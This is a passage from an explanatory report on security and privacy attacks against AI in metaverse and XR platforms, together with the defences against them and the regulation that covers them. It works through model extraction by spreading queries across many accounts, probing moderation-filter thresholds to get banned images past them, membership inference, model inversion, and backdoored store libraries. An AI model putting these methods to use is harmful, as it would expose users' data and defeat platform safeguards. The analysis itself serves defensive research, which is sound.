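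| Age estimation | An age group, or a pass or fail | Which faces pass | Few attempts; checks for a live face |

AI characters and generators are the easiest to imitate because each answer is a complete training example. The number of answers an attacker needs depends on how much of the behaviour they want to copy. If a company fine-tuned a virtual shopkeeper on 1,000 dialogues, a rival could start from a public language model and perhaps get a passable imitation from a similar number, which one account could collect in ten days at 100 exchanges a day. A character with broad knowledge would take far more. At the same daily rate, 133 accounts would need about a month to collect 400,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi. If each exchange lasted 15 seconds, each account would talk for 25 minutes a day, which looks like ordinary play.

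These copies would not include the platform's private user data unless the model output it. Asking a character for its hidden instructions is a separate attack.

Each query to a moderation model reveals much less. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above an unknown threshold between 0 and 10, and an attacker can choose the score of each test message. Every answer halves the range, so ten messages locate the threshold to within 0.01. But real messages can't be adjusted so finely, and a real filter uses thousands of features. At five queries per weight, the rate for the tiny 2016 network, copying a model the size of Roblox's 94-million-weight voice classifier would take 470 million queries. This extrapolation is crude and assumes that the model returns probabilities.

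Someone who only wants to get one banned image past the filter can test variations of it without copying the whole model. The platform's penalties then matter more than its query limits. If it suspends an account after five violations and blocks half of the test images, each account lasts for about ten tests, and 10,000 tests use up about 1,000 accounts. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that use a model's explanations to build closer copies with fewer queries. A filter that highlights the offending word helps attackers in the same way.

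### Membership inference and model inversion

An attacker using query extraction tries to copy a model's behaviour. An attacker can also use membership inference or model inversion to try to recover facts about the people in the training data, and neither method requires copying the model.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record, such as a recording of their hand movements, and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. Some records are easy for any model, though, so a better test compares the error with those of similar models that the attacker has trained without the record. If those models have an average error of 0.36 and the target model has an error of 0.01, the target probably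 trained on the record.

An attack that identifies members, the people whose data trained a model, more accurately than chance may still be nearly useless against a particular person. Suppose it recognises 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, and that one candidate in 1,000 was a member. Among a million candidates, it flags 600 members and 99,900 others, so only about 0.6% of the people it flags are members. Its flags would be correct much more often for an employer who knows that half of the staff took part in a headset trial whose data trained the model. Membership can also be sensitive if the training data came only from people with a certain illness.

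In model inversion, the attacker starts without the person's data and tries to reconstruct it. If a face recogniser has one output for each person i, the attacker looks for the picture x that maximises

Fᵢ(x),

the probability that the picture shows person i. The search may start from a blank image and change it step by step until a recognisable face appears. The result resembles what the model has learned about the person, which may not be any one training photograph.

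Tramèr and colleagues combined extraction with inversion to attack a simple model that recognised 40 faces. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries for each face, or around 800,000 for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then ran the inversion on the copy without querying the service again. The results looked the same as those from the original model, although the attackers had collected only one equation for every ten weights.

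Model inversion searches for an input that produces a chosen output, and it works best when that output corresponds to one person. A headset login model with a separate output for each registered user would meet this condition, but many recognisers instead compare numerical descriptions of faces or eyes. A gaze model returns angles, so finding an image that produces a certain angle doesn't identify a particular person.

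Language models can leak training data by repeating it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a company fine-tunes a character's language model on players' conversations, the character might repeat parts of them, though no such leak from a virtual world appears to have been published.

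### Identifying headset users from motion data

Leaked motion recordings could identify people even if the company had removed every name. For *Personal Identifiability of User Tracking Data During Observation of 360-Degree VR Video* (2020), Miller, Herrera and colleagues recorded 511 people watching videos in a headset. A model trained on less than five minutes of tracking data per person identified the right person 95% of the time. Each person's recordings came from a single session, so the way the headset sat on their head that day may have helped the model identify them.

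Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger group in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*. They used recordings of 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks with two virtual swords. The recordings covered several sessions. With five minutes of training data per person, their model identified players 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73.20% of the time from 10 seconds. But fast, repeated sword strokes may be more distinctive than the movements of someone standing in a virtual meeting. Both studies also needed earlier recordings of known people. Without these, someone could tell which anonymous recordings came from the same person but would need another source for the name.

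Both studies used AI to analyse motion data that the researchers already had, and neither attacked a trained model. They are therefore evidence about the harm from a leak, not about how often models leak. Gaze recordings may be similarly revealing, but these results come only from head and hand movement.

An attacker may have easier ways to get such data than querying a model. *Omniscience for the Masses* (2026), which reviewed 60 papers on metaverse and VR security, reports that both developers and ordinary users can retrieve sensitive data about other people in a virtual environment. It demonstrates several known attacks using only the world-building tools that platforms provide. Alkaeed, Qayyum and Qadir (2023), in *Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses*, add that platforms may hold profiles, payment details, device identifiers and records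 of whom users meet. A motion recording that links an anonymous avatar to one of those profiles would expose the rest of this data, and people can't change how they move as easily as they can change a password.

### Query limits, coarser answers and detection

A limit on queries per account hinders an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi sent its 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot's relayed questions came to fewer than six per account per day over ten days. A limit low enough to stop either would annoy honest users. If a platform allowed 20 generated objects per account per day, an attacker could still collect 100,000 in a month with 167 accounts. A designer who wanted 50 versions of a chair would have to wait until the third day for the last ten.

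Checking identities makes accounts more expensive, but it requires users to hand over more personal data. It also doesn't stop attackers from buying other people's past conversations, a problem that Tom's Hardware emphasises. In a virtual world, bystanders could record a public character's conversations without asking it anything.

Coarser answers help most with models that return numbers. In the linear example, suppose the service turns the sums into probabilities and rounds them to two decimals. The three answers become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1. Extra queries can reduce the error. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and that rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more effective than one that used labels alone. When the service returned only labels, attacks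 on their simple linear models needed about fifty times as many queries. A platform can easily withhold a chat filter's scores, but withholding the reason for a decision is harder, because a user whose message was blocked by mistake needs it to appeal. The platform also can't make a character's conversation much less precise without making the character worse.

Providers try to detect extraction by looking for use that doesn't resemble a person's. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs in the US advisory, which include round-the-clock activity, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and groups of accounts acting together. Anthropic also looks for many accounts sending variations of the same request. On a platform the size of Roblox, a detector that wrongly flagged one honest user in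 10,000 would flag about 13,800 a day. Popular quests would cause more false alarms, because thousands of players ask the same character the same question.

The response to an alarm can also harm honest users. The agencies suggest varying the answers given to suspected accounts or moving those accounts to a weaker model without notice. This does little harm in a game, where a shopkeeper character can be vague. But a translator or safety assistant that secretly gave worse answers could mislead an innocent user, so a visible limit or an identity check would be better there.

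### Watermarks and differential privacy

A company can hide a statistical pattern in its model's answers to recognise them later. This differs from marking the model's weights. For text, one method secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly prefer words from one half. In 400 words of ordinary text, about 200 would come from that half, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 240 would be four standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance. In a 16-word reply, the expected count is eight and the standard deviation is 2, so a count of ten would be weak evidence of the pattern.

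A model trained on enough marked text may pick up a weak form of the mark's preference for certain words, which would give the owner some evidence of copying. An attacker can weaken that evidence by rewording the answers before training. Marking also slightly limits the choice of words in answers to honest users, which matters more when the answers are short and precise. Tiny shifts in the surface of a generated 3D object could also carry a mark, but an attacker could try to remove the mark by rebuilding the surface with different points.

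Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. It requires that training would produce nearly the same range of models with or without any one person. Write M for the training procedure and D and D′ for two datasets that differ only in that person's data. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If a person is equally likely to be in the data or not, a membership inference attack can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 62% for an ε of 0.5 and 73% for an ε of 1, but 99.3% for an ε of 5, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε.

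Differential privacy doesn't prevent an attacker from copying a model through queries. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to 0. The resulting model is perfectly private because it reveals nothing about anyone in the data, yet an attacker can still easily solve for its weights.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model's weights and adding random noise to every change. Both make the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be greatest for unusual people, because the model has few examples like them to learn from. In hand tracking, this could mean more errors for someone with a missing finger. A headset records thousands of frames of the same person, and protecting each frame separately would leave the person's overall habits exposed. The limit therefore has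 to cover all of a person's recordings together, which requires more noise, or many more participants to keep the model useful.

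## Defences at the level of the platform

Robust aggregation, trigger reconstruction and model encryption each protect a single model. On a metaverse platform, the model runs alongside code, objects and other models from many suppliers, and an attack through one of them can succeed even if every model works correctly. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on real augmented reality software, but most of the defences below exist only as proposals, prototypes or simulations.

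### Code that shares a scene with the app

In the Evil Vizier demonstrations, a malicious library changed what a language model received. A library can also do harm without involving a model. In *When the User Is Inside the User Interface*, Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues studied apps that include another company's code, for example to display advertisements. They built five attacks, each on a different platform.

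| Platform | What the malicious code does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's ARKit | Puts a bait object in the same place as an advertisement | The user sees the bait, but the click goes to the advertisement |
| Microsoft's HoloLens | Surrounds an object, or the user, with an invisible box | The user can't select anything |
| Google's ARCore | Simulates the user's input | Objects respond to clicks that nobody made |
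| Meta's Oculus | Catches a click with an invisible object, then passes on a simulated one | The code observes the user while the app seems to work normally |
| WebXR, for browsers | Places an invisible object over a visible one | The visible object disappears |

Every platform allowed at least three of the five attacks. Web browsers can isolate an advertisement in a separate frame (an iframe), but none of the five platforms had an equivalent for 3D scenes. In *Shadowed Realities*, Mukherjee, Mohamed and colleagues found the same gap in WebXR, where an advertiser's script could induce clicks or extract sensitive information.

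A platform can't simply ban the features behind these attacks, because they also have legitimate uses. Pokémon Go uses invisible objects as placeholders, interior designers need objects that overlap, and a shooting game may simulate input to work out what a shot hits.

### Open stores and divided responsibility

The open stores that supply developers with objects, libraries and models can also contain copied work. High-quality 3D models are expensive to make, which gives people a reason to copy them, according to *VR-Themis* (2026), a paper on detecting cloned VR apps. A clone can look exactly like the original while containing different code.

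Checking an app from outside is difficult because game engines package their code in different ways. *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (2025) had to use separate methods for different engines. In some apps built with the Unreal engine, the study looked for module names such as PICOXRMotionTracking, which indicates that the app has requested body movement data but not what it does with the data.

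No single company can check everything. The headset maker controls the sensors and the operating system but usually sees only the finished app. The engine maker decides how components share a scene, and the store can reject an app or an object. The developer chooses the libraries and models, often without being able to inspect them. A backdoored gaze model could get past all four companies if each assumes that another has tested it.

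### Isolation and permissions

Android has a similar problem with libraries, which can access their host app's private data because they share its user ID and storage. *Research on Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps* (2021) describes two kinds of isolation. One gives the library its own, smaller set of permissions. The other blocks its direct requests to the system, so that it can get data only through the host app. The second approach leaves the operating system unchanged, but developers usually have to rewrite the functions that request data.

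A headset would also need isolation inside the scene. Most engines store a scene as a tree in which each object can contain others. A platform could give each library one branch and stop it from reading or changing the rest. This would not prevent clickjacking, because objects on separate branches can still occupy the same place. The engine would also have to send each click to the object the user can see.

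Cheng and colleagues recommend labelling each input with its origin. This technique is known from flat screens, but none of the five platforms had adopted it. With such labels, an "allow" button could ignore simulated clicks, which would help protect the approval prompts of AI assistants.

Permissions should also expire. *Security and Privacy Approaches in Mixed Reality* (2018) warns that an app's access to a resource may last indefinitely once granted, and describes protection layers that control the flow of data between apps and the device. A library that uses one picture of the room to arrange furniture does not need continuing access to the camera.

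### Signatures, origin records and monitoring

To sign a model or object, the supplier computes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and signs the hash with a private key. The device recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. This stops an outsider from swapping the file on its way to the headset, but a supplier can still sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

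Provenance records should cover finished models as well as training data. They should list the datasets and starting model a developer used, who labelled the examples, and which version of the model each app contains, so that the company can tell which models a bad dataset has affected.

Monitoring can catch problems that appear only while the app runs. Liu, Simhadri and Zhang (2025), in *Hunting Insecure UI Properties in Extended Reality*, built a Unity plugin that looks for overlapping and invisible objects. They tested it with a Quest 2 connected to a computer. The plugin compares objects in pairs, so a scene with n objects requires up to

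n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, or 499,500 for 1,000 objects. With that many objects, the frame rate was about 200 frames a second without the plugin and 75 with two scans a second. At 200 frames a second, each frame takes 5 milliseconds, so 75 frames account for only 375 milliseconds of each second. If scanning used the rest, each scan took about 0.3 seconds. A wearer would see the picture freeze twice a second, although the average of 75 frames sounds almost acceptable.

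With 350 objects, the same two scans lowered the rate only from about 450 to 410. Comparing only nearby objects would reduce the work further. But harmless scenes also contain overlapping and transparent objects, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither property proves malicious intent. The plugin also runs inside the app it protects, where a malicious library might be able to switch it off.

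### An imported object library, from submission to removal

In a hypothetical case, a studio submits a library of café furniture to a platform's store. The library contains 400 objects, code that lets visitors pick them up, and a small model that recognises how a hand grips a cup. The store checks the studio's identity and records a hash of every file. The studio must declare where it got the model and which data the library needs. A request for hand positions is reasonable, but the studio would have to explain a request for microphone access.

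Automated tests then compare the code's behaviour with the declaration and load every object in a test scene. Reviewers try the grip model on their own recordings. This would expose a model that works badly, but probably not one with a backdoor. The store signs version 1.0, and 30 apps include it. Their developers lock the apps to that version so that later ones aren't installed automatically.

Three months later the studio releases version 1.1. Its code waits a week, then puts an invisible box around a rival shop's "buy" button. The delay gets the code through review, and 12 of the 30 apps adopt the update. When visitors complain that the button doesn't work, the platform compares the records of the affected apps and finds that all 12 contain version 1.1. Without those records, the 12 developers might each spend days looking for a bug in their own code.

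The store blocks the new version, but this doesn't remove it from headsets. Unity normally builds a library into the finished app, so each developer has to release a corrected app unless the platform designed a way to disable the library remotely. The platform also removes the studio's objects from shared worlds and keeps copies as evidence.

Suppose the platform also trains its 3D generator on new store objects every month. To recover, it needs the last generator trained before the objects from version 1.1 arrived, or an older one if version 1.0 is also under suspicion. A copy from the day before the first complaint may already have been trained on the version 1.1 objects. The platform then retrains from the older copy without the studio's objects and tests the result before release. If it kept only the latest generator, it may have to train a new one from scratch.

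### Interviews with 23 XR developers

These controls depend on developers knowing about the threats. In *From Perception to Protection*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 professional XR developers for about 90 minutes each. All had published at least one XR project, and two had worked on apps with over a million downloads. The researchers contacted 412 qualified people through LinkedIn, and those who agreed to take part may be more interested in security than most.

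Before seeing any examples, the developers recalled an average of 0.9 types of XR attack, and six of them knew of none. The researchers then showed them seven categories:

- Shoulder surfing, or secretly recording users and bystanders.
- Side channels, such as working out what someone types from their movements.
- Input attacks, which alter or block input to the system.
- Social attacks, including harassment and deception.
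- Content attacks, which add malicious objects or impersonate people. The forged entries in shared maps belong here.
- Perception attacks, which manipulate what people perceive or remember.
- Physiology attacks, which cause disorientation or sickness.

On average, the developers had never heard of 3.7 of the study's seven categories. Data poisoning, backdoors and model theft were not among the seven, so the study can't show how well developers understand those three.

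The developers rated both the practicality and the importance of the attacks at a median of 6 out of 7. The medians were 7 for both among attacks they already knew, and 5 for practicality and 6 for importance among unfamiliar ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that ignorance leads developers to underestimate threats. That is plausible, but developers could also simply hear more about attacks that are easier to carry out. Eight developers considered social attacks the most important.

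Thirteen reported that XR developers tend to rely blindly on outside packages. Ten believed that data in an app without network functions needs no extra protection, but a malicious library inside such an app could still read it.

The developers disagreed about who should deal with the threats. Three said headset makers and governments should handle leaks through hardware, and a fourth thought developers could do little about them. Five considered physiology attacks less important because wearers can take off the headset or close their eyes. However, a developer of healthcare apps held the development team ultimately responsible for insecure packages. Cai and colleagues describe this as a diffusion of responsibility. They propose assigning each threat to a named party, with a checklist, and putting security reminders into the tools developers already use.

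Some developers also found store review lacking. Of the 14 who had published on Meta's Quest platforms, four said their apps had received no detailed security and privacy review, and five wanted Meta to improve the process. Four of the six who had published with Apple found its policies adequate. These numbers are too small to rank the two companies.

### Frameworks written for the metaverse

*A defensive model and implementation baseline for the metaverse and extended reality* (Qamar, 2025, PeerJ Computer Science) is meant as a checklist of defences for developers. It groups defences under privacy, authenticity, integrity, interoperability, forensics and incident reporting, then lists software functions that could implement them. For example, developers can let users block one another by calling a ready-made function in VRChat's or Decentraland's software. Qamar also suggests logging avatars'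 locations, sessions and transactions for incident reports.

The baseline is useful for ordinary safety features but offers little protection for AI models. Its three integrity features are age and content checks, blockchain records, and NFTs (blockchain tokens that record who owns a virtual item). Qamar says that XR systems must verify their libraries before use, but none of the three features does this. The evaluation covers the quality of the development tools and the security features of existing platforms, but does not measure how well a system built to the baseline resists attack.

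Other metaverse proposals concentrate on accounts, networks and virtual property. *Artificial Intelligence-based cybersecurity for the Metaverse* (Awadallah, Eledlebi and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI methods for authenticating users, detecting intrusions and protecting digital assets. *Securing the Metaverse* (Ali, Al-Khalidi and colleagues) proposes an intrusion detector that uses synthetic data. Both use AI for defence, which leaves open how to protect that AI's own training data.

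The most ambitious of these systems, DAI-TIRS, combines a detector of unusual behaviour with honeypots, which are decoys such as fake wallets that attract attackers and record their actions. Sharma, Sandhane and Katariya (2025) tested it in a metaverse simulated in Unity, against deepfake avatars, phishing chatbots and attempts to exploit smart contracts (programs that carry out blockchain transactions). They report a false positive rate of 5.9%, an average response time of 125 milliseconds and an accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 78.2% to 89.6% for three conventional systems.

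The results are hard to rely on. Sharma and colleagues don't state how many attacks or users the simulation included. They say the system froze contracts within 100 milliseconds, yet report an average of 125 milliseconds for the same action.

The detection rule is also unclear. It assigns each event x a value from the normal distribution,

P(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−(x−μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the user's average behaviour and σ its standard deviation, and blocks an avatar when P(x) falls below a threshold such as 0.05. But this formula gives a density, which depends on the units of measurement. If the length of a user's sessions has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, even a perfectly average session has a density of only 0.04, so the rule would block it. Measured in hours, the same session has a density of 2.4 and passes. The actual software may handle this correctly, but the paper doesn't explain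 how.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If the system made one decision a day about each of Roblox's 138 million daily users, a rate of 5.9% would produce about 8 million false alarms a day.

Sharma and colleagues did not test DAI-TIRS against data poisoning or model theft. The defence learned from the attackers' behaviour in the honeypots, but no attacker studied the defence and changed tactics. A real impersonator could copy the victim's usual login times and movements to look normal. An attacker who recognised a honeypot could also feed it misleading behaviour, which would poison the detector.

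### What a blockchain record can prove

A blockchain links its entries by hashes. If dᵢ is the i-th entry and H the hash function, the chain stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, dᵢ).

Qamar recommends blockchain because changing an entry changes its hash and the hash of every later entry, so anyone with an earlier copy of the chain can notice the change.

The chain can show that nobody changed an entry after it arrived, but not that the entry was true. If an attacker labels 250 insults as benign and the platform puts them on a chain, the chain will preserve 250 wrong labels. Similarly, a permanent record of a false "dig safe" sign's upload would not make the sign true. NFTs have a similar limit. Qamar notes that they provide evidence against misuse of a virtual asset but do not prevent its theft.

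A permanent record can still help an investigation. Suppose a company records the hash of its training data on the day it trains a model. If an auditor later asks for the data, the company can't secretly hand over a cleaned version, because its hash would differ. This doesn't require a blockchain, since the company could put the hash in a signed log and give copies to independent organisations.

Blockchains also have drawbacks. Qamar acknowledges that blockchain transactions need more storage, take longer and cost more than ordinary ones, and that XR devices have little memory. A platform could keep the chain on servers and record only hashes on it, but it would then have to store the data elsewhere and protect it by other means.

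### Guidance from NIST, MITRE and OWASP

General guidance on AI security covers attacks on models better than the metaverse frameworks do. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published in 2025 by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, as well as prompt injection for generative models. It also describes defences and their limits, but sets no legal requirements. A platform could use it to check the threat model for each component for gaps.

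MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. The countermeasures include verifying models and code with signatures, recording the origin of datasets, limiting queries and combining different kinds of sensors. Sharma and colleagues based DAI-TIRS on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, but ATLAS would have been a better basis for testing attacks on AI.

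The software security foundation OWASP offers the most practical advice for protecting assistants and AI characters. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications includes prompt injection, poisoning, weak supply chains and giving a model too much power. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of components, checking the source of models and granting an assistant only the permissions it needs. The list is much less useful for gaze tracking or room mapping.

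All three documents are voluntary, and none was written specifically for immersive systems.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the system's provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, model evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum success rate for backdoor attacks.

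Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, so the same gaze model can fall under Article 15 in one product and not in another.

| Immersive component | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Gaze model in a game's menu | Not high-risk |
| Gaze model that evaluates employees' attention during training | Probably high-risk, as monitoring of workers |
| Model that infers emotions from face or gaze | High-risk in general; banned at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
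| Tracking model that guides a surgeon | High-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Iris recognition used only to unlock a headset | Outside the high-risk category for biometrics |
| Facial age estimation | Unclear; may count as biometric categorisation |
| Chat moderation, 3D generation and game characters | Usually not high-risk |

The classifications in the table are interpretations, and a court or regulator could disagree. They suggest that Article 15 will not cover much of the AI that most metaverse users deal with.

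It doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet either. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as monitoring workers, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

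The Act also partly addresses divided responsibility. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help needed to comply. But the rule exempts most free and open-source components. A developer who downloads a free gaze model from GitHub and uses it to monitor employees would therefore have to meet Article 15 without any promise of help from the people who trained it.
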